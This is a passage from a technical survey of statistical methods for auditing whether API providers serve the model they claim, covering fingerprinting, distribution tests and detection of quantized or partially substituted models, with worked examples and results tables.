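Detection was weaker when the substitute was more expensive than the claimed model. The method caught 72 of 85 such substitutions. Ten of the 13 misses involved GPT-4.1-nano, a budget model with 109 questions and a bound of 15.3%. Flagship models' answers differed from its record on only 17% to 21% of questions, because they were also correct on most of the questions it answered correctly. In the other direction, GPT-4.1-nano's answers differed from the flagship models' records on 72% to 79% of questions. Few providers would want to substitute a better model,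 so this weakness matters mainly to researchers who need one exact version.

The method also worked despite the kind of added text that hurt one-word questions. *KBF* tested five models in six set-ups, which varied the system prompt, the temperature and whether the service supplied retrieved documents. The method raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the genuine model and caught all 60 substitutions. The two-sample test from Gao and colleagues also caught all 60 but flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. A broader run of all 16 models in five other set-ups produced two false alarms in 80 trials, both from a budget model with an unusually inconsistent record.

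The records lasted reasonably well. In September 2026, almost six months after making the first records, the researchers retested 11 services, and ten still matched their records. The exception was GLM-5, whose discrepancy rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

Audits are cheap at the prices *KBF* recorded. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the original 16 models, cost \$0.24 per audit, and GPT-6 Astra cost \$0.67. Building question sets for six flagship models cost \$7.07 in total, and an auditor can reuse each set until its reference model changes. The main practical disadvantage compared with one-word questions is that each claimed model needs its own question set.

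### Coarser and finer fingerprints

Other methods differ in what they ask and in what they count as a different model. An early example, *LLMmap* (2024), sends questions designed to reveal differences between models and uses a trained machine-learning model to identify the version from the answers. According to Parikh, *LLMmap* identified 42 versions with over 95% accuracy from eight questions.

*LLMmap* has done less well in later tests with newer models and varied prompts. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) put 12 models behind 18 system prompts, most of them written for real applications such as coding help or shopping advice. *LLMmap* ranked the right model first 37% of the time when its reference answers came from one general prompt, and 57% when they covered the other prompts as well. When *KBF* added 16 recent models to *LLMmap*'s library and tested it without added prompts, *LLMmap*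 misidentified five of the 16 genuine services.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, reduced the answer to a single word or number. He gave 165 models ten tasks, such as flipping a coin or naming a random city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Models are very bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

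Bruckner's test compares a service's answers with the record of the claimed model and accepts the claim if their average Jensen–Shannon divergence is below a threshold. A lower threshold catches more substitutes but rejects more genuine models. The equal error rate, the error rate when both kinds of error are equally common, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 requests.

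These answers also give limited evidence of a model's ancestry. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Further training can erase the resemblance. For example, one Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama.

Bruckner's fingerprint also detects differences between hosts of the same model. In most of the 34 pairs of hosts he compared, the two hosts were closer to each other than different models usually are. But ten pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. He treats these ten as anomalies to investigate and lists harmless explanations, such as permitted quantization.

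The most detailed form of identification aims to recognise a model's configuration as well as the model itself. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or the words "car" and "sun". They converted each sequence to bits, calculated 57 statistics, many of them from a standard test suite for random number generators, and trained a classifier on the results. Their 237 targets were versions of 25 open models with different temperatures, system prompts, precision levels or safety training.

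The classifier identified the exact configuration 60% of the time from eight sequences, 77% from 32, and 83% from 64. *LLMmap*, retrained for the same task, reached at most 33%. The classifier almost never confused different underlying models. Most of its errors were between configurations of the same model, especially ones that differed only in their system prompt or precision.

How sensitive a test should be depends on what the auditor needs to detect. Richardeau and colleagues designed their method for regulators who want to know whether a service still behaves as it did when they evaluated it, so a new system prompt should count as a change. A customer who was promised only a particular set of weights would get false alarms from the same method. *KBF* tends to miss changes instead. It didn't flag any of nine hosts serving quantized copies, which is the right result only if the provider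 was free to quantize.

### When the model is missing from the record

A closed-set method assumes that the true model is one of its candidates. If a service runs a model outside Parikh's 94 candidates, the highest score will go to the recorded model with the most similar answers, which is usually a related model.

Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, shows how close such a relative can be. Its nearest neighbour among Parikh's models is, by a wide margin, the open model Qwen3 235B, whose nearest neighbour is Palmyra. Bruckner found the two to be 0.141 apart, almost the same as the typical distance of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. If Palmyra had been missing from either record, the method would almost certainly have identified it as Qwen3 235B, though this closeness doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra on Qwen.

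A configuration missing from the recordings can cause the same mistake. Parikh recorded Kimi K2.5 only with its default setting, in which it reasons before answering. When he tested the model at three other hosts with reasoning turned off, the method identified it as the older Kimi K2 at all three.

For an audit, naming the wrong substitute is a fairly small problem, since the service still fails to match the claimed model. A worse error is possible if the provider serves an unrecorded, modified copy whose nearest recorded relative is the claimed model, because the method would report the claimed model as the best match.

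An open-set method can answer "none of these". The obvious approach is to require a minimum score, but scores vary between services for reasons unrelated to the model. Li and colleagues instead look at the gap between the best and second-best candidates and accept the best one only if

$$s_1 - s_2 \ge \tau$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest similarity scores. As they raised the threshold $\tau$, the method rejected more unknown models but also refused to name more of the known ones. A small gap can also mean that the record contains two very similar models and the service is running one of them.

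Richardeau and colleagues found open-set identification much harder than choosing from a fixed list. They trained a detector by treating known configurations as unknown in turn, then tested it with 10% of the configurations missing from the known set. It caught 41% of the missing ones, but only 23% of the configurations it flagged as unseen were actually missing. Flagging at random would have been right about 10% of the time. The task was hard because in 91% of the missing cases, the closest known configuration differed in just one respect, such as the temperature.

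An auditor who only wants to check the provider's claim can avoid much of this difficulty, because the tests from *KBF* and Bruckner compare the service only with the claimed model. These tests can still miss a substitute whose answers closely resemble the claimed model's. Naming the substitute requires a list of candidates, and Xi (2026) argues in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* that "cannot attribute" should be an ordinary result of such an audit.

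### Why the model's own name is weak evidence

In the tests described earlier, Cai and colleagues found that simply asking a model what it is reveals at best its family and developer, and that a hidden prompt can change the reply. Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026 without a developer's name, provides further evidence. Xi reports that users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself and never got a credible answer. Six days after the model's release, the Chinese company Zhipu AI revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

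Models can also give a wrong name when nobody is trying to hide anything. Some user-run copies of models from the same family as Ox Alpha gave their name as Claude, probably because a model learns to describe itself from training text, which can include other models' conversations. Even a truthful answer may be too vague. When Xi asked GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash on the developer's own service, both answered that they were GLM by Z.ai, so a customer couldn't tell from that answer which of the two was responding.

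A system prompt can easily give a model a false name, but this seems to have little effect on the model's other answers. *KBF* used a system prompt to tell 15 other models that they were Claude Opus 4.6, then asked each one its own set of factual questions. All 15 still matched their own records.

When a model names itself, a name that contradicts the provider's claim is more informative than one that agrees with it, since a provider pretending to serve one model has no reason to make the model it serves claim to be another. Parikh found that a service sold as Llama 4 Maverick called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, while Maverick on two other hosts named Llama and Meta every time. Models sometimes misname themselves, so he used this only to support the evidence from one-word answers and billing records, which also pointed to Gemma.

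## Detecting quantized, fine-tuned and otherwise close variants

The questions in the previous section work because models differ in the words they tend to use and the facts they can reproduce. A quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy of the claimed model keeps most of these traits, so its most common answers are usually the same as the original's. But the frequencies of its answers change, and the auditor has to compare whole distributions of answers to detect this.

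A close variant's answer frequencies can differ only slightly from the genuine model's. Suppose the genuine model answers a question with "blue", "green" and "teal" 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a quantized copy does so 66%, 22% and 12% of the time. Using this question alone and a standard chi-squared test with a 5% false alarm rate, an auditor would need about 1,200 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the copy. Longer answers help, because every token is another place where the frequencies can differ.

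### Why simpler checks miss quantized copies

Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from text written by its 8-bit copies. They used four models, two 8-bit formats and 10,000 training texts per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had reached about 98% when telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% when telling apart models of different sizes from one series.

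Benchmark scores were little better. Llama 3 70B solved 88.4% of a set of maths word problems and its 8-bit copy solved 87.5%, but each score varied by almost two points between runs. On a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher than the original. A benchmark records only whether each answer is right or wrong, which discards most of the information about how the model answers. If the provider didn't disclose the temperature, even a clear drop in score wouldn't establish that the model had changed, since a high temperature also lowers scores.

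### Model Equality Testing

The test from Gao and colleagues, Model Equality Testing, uses full answers. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the reference and from the service, then checks whether answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. The measure of resemblance, called a kernel, is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token:

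$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of answer $y$, and $L$ is the maximum length. The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z)$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are reference answers and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service. If the two sources have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the auditor averages over them.

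Suppose the auditor asks for a shade of paint and collects three two-token answers from each source. The reference gives "dark blue", "dark blue" and "dark green". The service gives "light green", "light green" and "dark green". Within each group, the three pairs of answers match in 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 4/3. The nine pairs that cross the groups have six matches in total, an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is therefore

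$$\tfrac{4}{3}+\tfrac{4}{3}-2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{4}{3}$$

To check whether 4/3 is unusually large, the auditor can use a permutation test, the shuffling method in Stability Monitor. With only six answers, the auditor can try all 20 ways of splitting them into two groups of three. Four splits give 4/3 and the rest give less. The p-value, the share of splits with a statistic at least as large as the observed one, is therefore 4/20, or 20%, and the auditor can't reject the claim. Three answers from each source are never enough to reject it at the 5% level, because swapping the two groups gives the same statistic, so the p-value is at least 2/20. A real audit has too many splits to list, so the software tries several hundred random ones. An auditor with plenty of reference answers can instead compare many pairs of genuine samples to see how large the statistic gets by chance.

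With this kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it cannot distinguish a service that splits its answers evenly between "dark blue" and "light green" from one that splits them evenly between "dark green" and "light blue". A kernel that counts only identical answers would separate the two, but it is of little use on long texts, where a small sample may contain no two identical answers. Gao and colleagues found that counting matching tokens worked best in small samples for most of the changes they tried.

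They tested it on 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet in one of five languages for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each source and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power across several kinds of change was 77.4%. The table shows how power varied between models.

| Reference model | Power against 4-bit copy | Power against 8-bit copy | False alarm rate |
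|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test detected the 8-bit Gemma copy no more often than it wrongly flagged the original. Cai and colleagues also found that power stayed below 20% for 8-bit copies of smaller models. To interpret a pass, an auditor therefore needs to measure the test's power for that particular model by first running it on a quantized copy.

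Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate, and the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data. This was true even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test also had 100% power to distinguish every pair of different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was about 75%. For those comparisons they had to match characters instead of tokens, which makes the test weaker.

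### Ranking one answer among many

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The test compares that answer with 100 answers from a private copy of the claimed model. The auditor needs the model's weights, so the test works only for open models.

The private copy first scores each answer. At every position, it ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the actual tokens' ranks. An answer made entirely of first-ranked tokens scores 0, and one whose three tokens ranked first, first and fourth scores $(0+0+\ln 4)/3=0.46$. A high score means the wording is unusual for the claimed model.

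The auditor then finds where the service's score falls among the $m$ reference scores for the same prompt. If $b$ reference answers score lower and $t$ have the same score, the rank is

$$r=\frac{b+u\,t}{m}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 70 of the 100 reference answers, ties with ten, and $u$ is 0.3, its rank is 0.73.

If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a substitute tends to choose words that the claimed model finds less likely, the ranks bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

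$$\omega^2=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(q_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the ranks in increasing order. With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give $\omega^2=0.02$. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45.

Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with Model Equality Testing, allowing each 100 answers from the service. The rank test used one answer to each of 100 prompts taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, and Model Equality Testing used ten answers to each of ten prompts. The power figures below are averages over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests, so they understate the power against a provider that always uses the substitute.

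| Substitute | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts (two models) | 85.8% to 89.5% | 75.3% to 81.6% |

The rank test easily detected hidden jailbreak prompts, which are added instructions that make a model ignore its safety rules. It also had higher power than Model Equality Testing against all three 4-bit copies, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. With programming questions, the rank test's average power against the 4-bit Gemma copy fell to 13.6%.

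Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples each, using either harmless instructions or harmful question-and-answer pairs. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data. It also had the highest power when they replaced one of five open models entirely with another.

### Asking for one token many times

The auditor can also measure a few short distributions precisely instead of collecting long answers. Wu and colleagues use 12 fixed prompts and request a single token 50 times for each, for a total of 600 requests. The reference source requires only 12 requests because it provides token probabilities. The researchers group rare tokens into a shared "other" category.

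For each prompt, they compare the service's frequencies $\theta_i$ with the reference probabilities $\pi_i$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_i\theta_i\ln\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose the reference probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the service gives those answers 25, 15 and 10 times out of 50. The divergence is 0.092. Even the genuine model would average about 0.02, because 50 answers rarely match the true probabilities exactly. Wu and colleagues estimate this baseline by simulation and subtract it, which here would leave about 0.07. They also smooth the counts slightly. They call the average over the 12 prompts average fidelity loss.

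A DeepSeek model on the developer's own service scored −0.0007 when compared with itself. Six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all of them. The lowest of these six scores belonged to a service labelled as 8-bit, so a larger score doesn't necessarily mean lower precision. The scores also had little detectable relationship with the hosts' accuracy on a science benchmark. The test evidently detects some difference between the hosts and the developer's service, but doesn't identify its cause.

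An average can hide occasional bad runs, so Wu and colleagues add a second measurement. They have each service generate 20 sequences of 500 tokens. For each token, they calculate how surprising it is under the reference probabilities and subtract the surprise expected from the reference model at that point. The host StreamLake had the smallest median deviation of the seven services, but its worst run deviated more than any of the developer's runs. This result warrants further investigation, but 20 runs per service are too few to measure how often such runs occur.

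### Inputs on the edge between two answers

A small change in a model affects its output much more on some inputs than on others. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, where two possible next tokens are tied or nearly tied.

As the earlier formula for near-ties implies, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the two scores changes the first token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta/T$ at temperature $T$. The sampling variance of one answer is $p(1-p)$, so the squared ratio of signal to noise is

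$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\left(p(1-p)\,\delta/T\right)^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\delta^2}{T^2}$$

As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit at an exact tie, where $p(1-p)$ is always 1/4, but falls to zero otherwise, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially. For example, changing the gap by 0.1 from a tie moves $p$ from 50% to 52.5% at $T=1$, but to 99.3% at $T=0.02$. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens.

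Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are common in practice because of rounding and the other sources of variation described earlier, which also make exact matching unreliable. To find ties, the auditor sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later requests three more for each. If a small change has broken a tie, the same token will appear every time. But one input isn't enough, because an unchanged service with two equally likely tokens would also give three identical answers 25% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the difference between old and new frequencies over all five inputs.

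The method, called B3IT, was tested on nine small models that had been altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise, but not by quantization. Accuracy here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. B3IT reached 0.90 at a cost of \$2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, and 0.87 even when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed \$67 a year to reach 0.88.

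The method is also practical on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 services, depending on how hard they searched. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting a Mistral model's name to a different model.

B3IT only detects changes since its baseline. Using the developer's answers as the baseline for another host would be risky, because honest hosts could easily differ on inputs chosen for their sensitivity. An input that is on the border at one host is more likely to be on the border at another host of the same model, but the association is modest (odds ratio 2.4).

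### When the tests accuse honest providers

The same sensitivity causes false alarms in the other tests. Zhu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of Mistral's answers. This shifted every character by one position, and Model Equality Testing rejected the service every time. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank test had rejected the service 19% of the time. Running the same model on a different type of GPU also raised Model Equality Testing's false alarm rate to between 8% and 14%.

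Hidden prompts are a bigger problem. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept several models' weights fixed and changed only the system message, so every rejection was a false positive. The table shows how many models each test rejected. The last column is their own test, which is based on which tools the model chooses.

| Added system message | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | Tool choices |
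|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Safety policy | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Instructions for running an agent | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In one probe, the auditor asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers it four tools, which are functions the model can ask other software to run. The tools have identical descriptions but different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". Models consistently prefer some of these tools to others, and Wang and colleagues expected a system prompt to change these preferences less than it changes the wording of an answer.

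The auditor uses 20 such tasks, asks each one 50 times and shuffles the order of the tools each time. The test sums the squared differences between how often the reference and the service choose each tool in each task, then sets the threshold with a permutation test. This is again the MMD, with a kernel that counts only identical choices, which works here because there are only a few possible answers. The test separated all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never rejected a model compared with itself.

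The tool test ignores prompts, but it can also miss real changes to the weights. All three tests accepted 8-bit copies of two models. At 4 bits, the two text tests rejected both copies, while the tool test rejected the Llama copy but accepted the Qwen copy. A customer who cares about quantization would also need a text test and would have to tolerate its false alarms.

### Testing against every permitted configuration

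Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CertClaim* that legitimate changes to a coding agent can alter its behaviour more than substituting a close variant of the model does. A coding agent reads, edits and runs code over many steps, and its provider may legitimately add a system prompt, change the sampling settings or turn off reasoning. They measured how far the behaviour of Qwen3.5-27B moved from its default configuration, in units of its ordinary variation. Three legitimate changes had median distances between 4.6 and 13.5, while a 4-bit copy, a copy with its refusals removed and a third, lightly edited copy were only 1.7 to 3.1 away. A test that tolerates differences large enough to accept the legitimate changes would therefore also accept all three copies.

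When a test compares a service with only one reference configuration, more data can cause more false alarms. If an honest service differs at all from that configuration, a large enough sample will reveal the difference and the test will reject the service. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. Both Model Equality Testing and the rank test rejected honest Qwen services with reasoning turned off in every audit.

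Their solution is to list every permitted configuration, collect genuine answers under each one, and reject the provider's claim only if none of them can explain the service's behaviour. If $p_g$ is the p-value for configuration $g$, the rule is to reject when

$$\max_{g} p_g\le\alpha$$

The provider's claim is rejected only if the test rejects every listed configuration. An honest provider uses one of them, and the test rejects that one with probability at most $\alpha$, so the overall false alarm rate is also at most $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues had used a simple version of this rule, accepting a service if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights.

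CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence, including the agent's working habits, its token choices and its answers to separate questions. A single configuration must fit all of this evidence. Otherwise, a quantized copy could pass if its working habits fit the model with reasoning on and its token choices fit the model with reasoning off.

CertClaim's false alarm rate was statistically compatible with the 5% target in all 18 combinations of claimed model, agent software and task set. Model Equality Testing met that standard in one combination and the tool-choice test in none, so the tool-choice test's resistance to prompts didn't extend to the wider range of changes in these experiments. CertClaim also separated substitutes from honest services with an average score of 0.992 on the scale Chauvin and colleagues used. The score fell to 0.877 for models made by blending the claimed weights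 with those of a related model.

This approach requires a much larger reference record, because the auditor needs genuine answers under every permitted configuration, and each claim in these experiments had six to nine. The guarantee also depends on the list of configurations being complete, since an honest provider using an unlisted prompt could still fail.

### What counts as the same version

What counts as the same version has to depend on what the provider promised. Lu and colleagues accepted the official 8-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B as a permitted configuration but treated the official 4-bit copy as a substitute. Both come from the model's developer, and a different contract could reasonably set a different limit.

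For an auditor, "same version" can mean that the answers are consistent with at least one configuration that the provider's promise allows. This is a weaker standard than having the same weights. An 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B would meet it in most of the tests above even if the provider had promised full precision, because those tests have almost no power to detect the quantized copy.

Providers often don't specify exactly what they promise to serve. Of the nine companies whose services Gao and colleagues examined in 2024, only two disclosed optimizations that could change the answers. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching. When a provider doesn't state the precision or any prompts it adds, the auditor can report the result for each plausible configuration separately. Knowing that a service matches the 4-bit copy and not the full-precision model is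 useful to customers even if the provider promised neither.

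## Detecting substitution on only a fraction of requests

Most of the audits described so far compare a service that always runs the claimed model with one that never does. A provider can also mix the two. Suppose it picks requests at random and answers a fraction $e$ of them with the substitute. If $P$ is the distribution of the claimed model's answers to a probe and $R$ is the substitute's, the service's answers come from the mixture

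$$Q_e=(1-e)\,P+e\,R$$

The fraction $e$ is the substitution rate. Honest service has $e=0$ and full substitution has $e=1$.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues used this model to check how well Model Equality Testing detects random mixing. They took answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and replaced some with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which was the same as its false alarm rate, so it failed to detect the substitution.

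The reason is that the test compares averages over all the answers. Mixing moves the service's average only a fraction $e$ of the way towards the substitute's, and the MMD is a squared distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(Q_e,P)=e^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(R,P)$$

At $e=0.2$, only 4% of the signal is left. Newer methods examine answers one at a time. Each substituted answer comes entirely from the substitute model, however rare substitution is, so a few telltale answers among many ordinary ones may be enough to reveal it.

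### How many probes it takes

Suppose first that the claimed model never gives a tell and the substitute gives one with probability $q$. A probe then produces a tell with probability $eq$, and the chance of seeing none in $m$ probes is $(1-eq)^m$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, the auditor needs

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-eq)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{eq}$$

With $q=0.5$ and a 5% chance of missing the substitution, the audit takes 59 probes at $e=0.1$ and 598 when substitution is ten times rarer, at $e=0.01$.

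If the claimed model itself gives tells in a fraction $a=0.05$ of its replies, the service's tell rate is $a+e(q-a)$, which is 7.25% at $e=0.05$. A single tell no longer proves substitution, so the auditor has to count tells. At this value of $e$, 119 probes would be enough if the claimed model gave no tells. With honest tells, they produce about six tells from an honest provider and about nine from the mixing one. The honest count has a standard deviation of 2.4, so many honest providers would reach nine by chance.

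More probes help, but slowly. The expected number of extra tells is $m\,e(q-a)$, while the standard deviation of the honest count is $\sqrt{m\,a(1-a)}$. For a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power, the first has to be about 3.3 times the second, which gives

$$m\approx\frac{3.3^2\,a(1-a)}{e^2(q-a)^2}$$

Halving $e$ halves the number of extra tells per probe, so the auditor needs four times as many probes. The table compares the two cases for $q=0.5$. The last column also accounts for the extra variation in the mixed service's count, which matters most at the higher rates.

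| Substitution rate | Probes needed, no honest tells | Probes needed, 5% honest tells |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | about 350 |
| 5% | 119 | about 1,200 |
| 1% | 598 | about 26,000 |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. The number of requests the auditor needs grows like $1/e$ if the auditor can find answers that the substitute gives often and the claimed model almost never gives, and like $1/e^2$ otherwise.

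An auditor might therefore define a tell more strictly, so that the claimed model almost never produces one. This works if the substitute still produces tells, but the auditor has to confirm from the reference record that the claimed model rarely does. If a single tell is enough to flag the service, an audit of $m$ probes has a false alarm rate of up to $ma$, where $a$ is the chance that a genuine answer is a tell. Keeping the false alarm rate to 5% therefore requires $a$ to be no more than $0.05/m$. If none of $N$ genuine answers is a tell, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that $a$ is below about $3/N$. The auditor therefore needs about 60 genuine answers for every probe, or roughly 3,500 for the 59-probe audit. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 genuine answers and a demanding probe, the actual false alarm rate was 9% to 14%.

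### Random digits and a budget fixed in advance

IRIS, a system that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, prompts a service for random output, such as a coin flip, a number from 1 to 100 or a string of eight digits. Like the fingerprinting methods described earlier, it works because each model's answers deviate from true randomness in a distinctive way.

The auditor first collects replies from the claimed model and from a set of likely substitutes, and trains a classifier on 179 features of the text, such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs are. For any reply $y$, the classifier estimates the probability that the claimed model wrote it. The score is

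$$s(y)=-\ln \hat P(\text{claimed model}\mid y)$$

A reply scores 0.11 if the classifier gives it a 90% probability, and 4.6 if the probability is 1%. A reply counts as a tell if its score is above a threshold, which the auditor sets using genuine replies that the classifier hasn't seen.

The auditor then measures $a$ for the claimed model and $q$ for each likely substitute, and chooses the smallest substitution rate worth detecting. For each type of question, IRIS calculates how many probes are needed to detect that rate, even for the substitute that is hardest to detect, and it selects the cheapest type. The number of probes and the thresholds stay fixed during the audit.

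The share of tells in the audit, $f$, also gives an estimate of the substitution rate:

$$\hat e=\frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

Suppose 12 of 80 replies are tells, so $f$ is 15%. If the advertised model produces tells at a rate of $a=5\%$ and the substitute at $q=50\%$, the estimated share of substituted requests is $0.10/0.45$, or about 22%. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute won't know $q$ either, but can set it to 1, its highest possible value, which lowers the estimate to about 11%.

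To test IRIS, Zhang and colleagues collected real replies from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed them in known proportions. They tried all 272 ordered pairs of claimed model and substitute, but reported results only for the 218 pairs where the substitute's tell rate was at least 15 percentage points higher than the claimed model's. Each audit used 80 probes.

| True substitution rate | Share of audits flagged | Average estimate |
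|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

The 85% power at a 30% substitution rate is an average over easy and hard pairs. Only 64% of the 218 pairs reached 95% power at that rate, or about half of all 272. Many of the excluded pairs are close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models or two from the GPT-4 series, and a provider may well substitute a relative. In other excluded pairs, the claimed model's random output wasn't distinctive enough for a substitute's output to look odd. When the researchers removed the substitute from the classifier's training data, power at the 30% rate fell only to 78%, so IRIS can detect a model that wasn't in its training data.

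Some pairs also had false alarm rates far above the average, including one at 56%. The worst cases occurred when a fresh sample of genuine replies happened to contain no tells, so the honest tell rate appeared to be zero. A more cautious test lowered the average false alarm rate to 0.65%, but one pair still had a rate of 39%. The test also reduced power at the 30% substitution rate from 85% to 78%.

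The planned budgets were also too small. In a separate check, IRIS chose the number of probes that should have given 90% power at a 30% substitution rate. It used 112 probes on average, but average power was 73%, and only 18% of the pairs reached the target. Each plan relied on tell rates measured from about 33 replies, too few for a reliable calculation.

*KBF* reports an outside test of IRIS, run by the developers of a competing method, in which IRIS wrongly flagged four of 16 genuine services. The audits in this test assumed an honest tell rate of 5%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the rate again just before the audits in their main experiment. This may explain some of the difference in results. It would be sensible for an auditor to measure the rate again before each audit.

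### Factual questions sent in batches

The factual-recall method in *KBF* needs a different test for partial substitution because it sends up to ten questions in one request. The provider chooses a model once per request, so all ten answers come from the same model. An auditor who sends 300 questions in batches of ten makes only 30 requests, each routed independently. At a 5% substitution rate, there is a 21% chance ($0.95^{30}$) that every request goes to the genuine model. Sending the questions one at a time would make that chance negligible but require ten times as many requests.

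The extended test therefore treats each request as one observation. The auditor sends every request to the suspect service twice and to the trusted reference once, and works out what share of the answers in each reply disagrees with the stored ones. The test statistic is

$$T=n_{\text{higher}}-n_{\text{lower}}$$

where $n_{\text{higher}}$ is the number of the suspect's replies with a larger share of discrepancies than the reference's reply to the same request, and $n_{\text{lower}}$ is the number with a smaller share. Ties don't count. If the provider is honest, all three replies come from the same model and any of them could equally well have been the reference's. The auditor can therefore relabel one reply per request at random as the reference, recalculate $T$ many times, and flag the service if fewer than 5% of the results are as high as the real one.

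*KBF* tested detection of partial substitution on eight pairs of models. Against budget substitutes, the test reached 95% power at substitution rates between 15% and 34%, depending on the pair. Against substitutes of the same class as the claimed model, it needed rates between 22% and 55%. The hardest pair, GLM-5 substituted for Claude Sonnet 4.6, needed a rate of 75% with only one round of requests to the suspect. These results come from simulations that drew on stored answers, so they don't include any drift in the services between the reference check and the audit.

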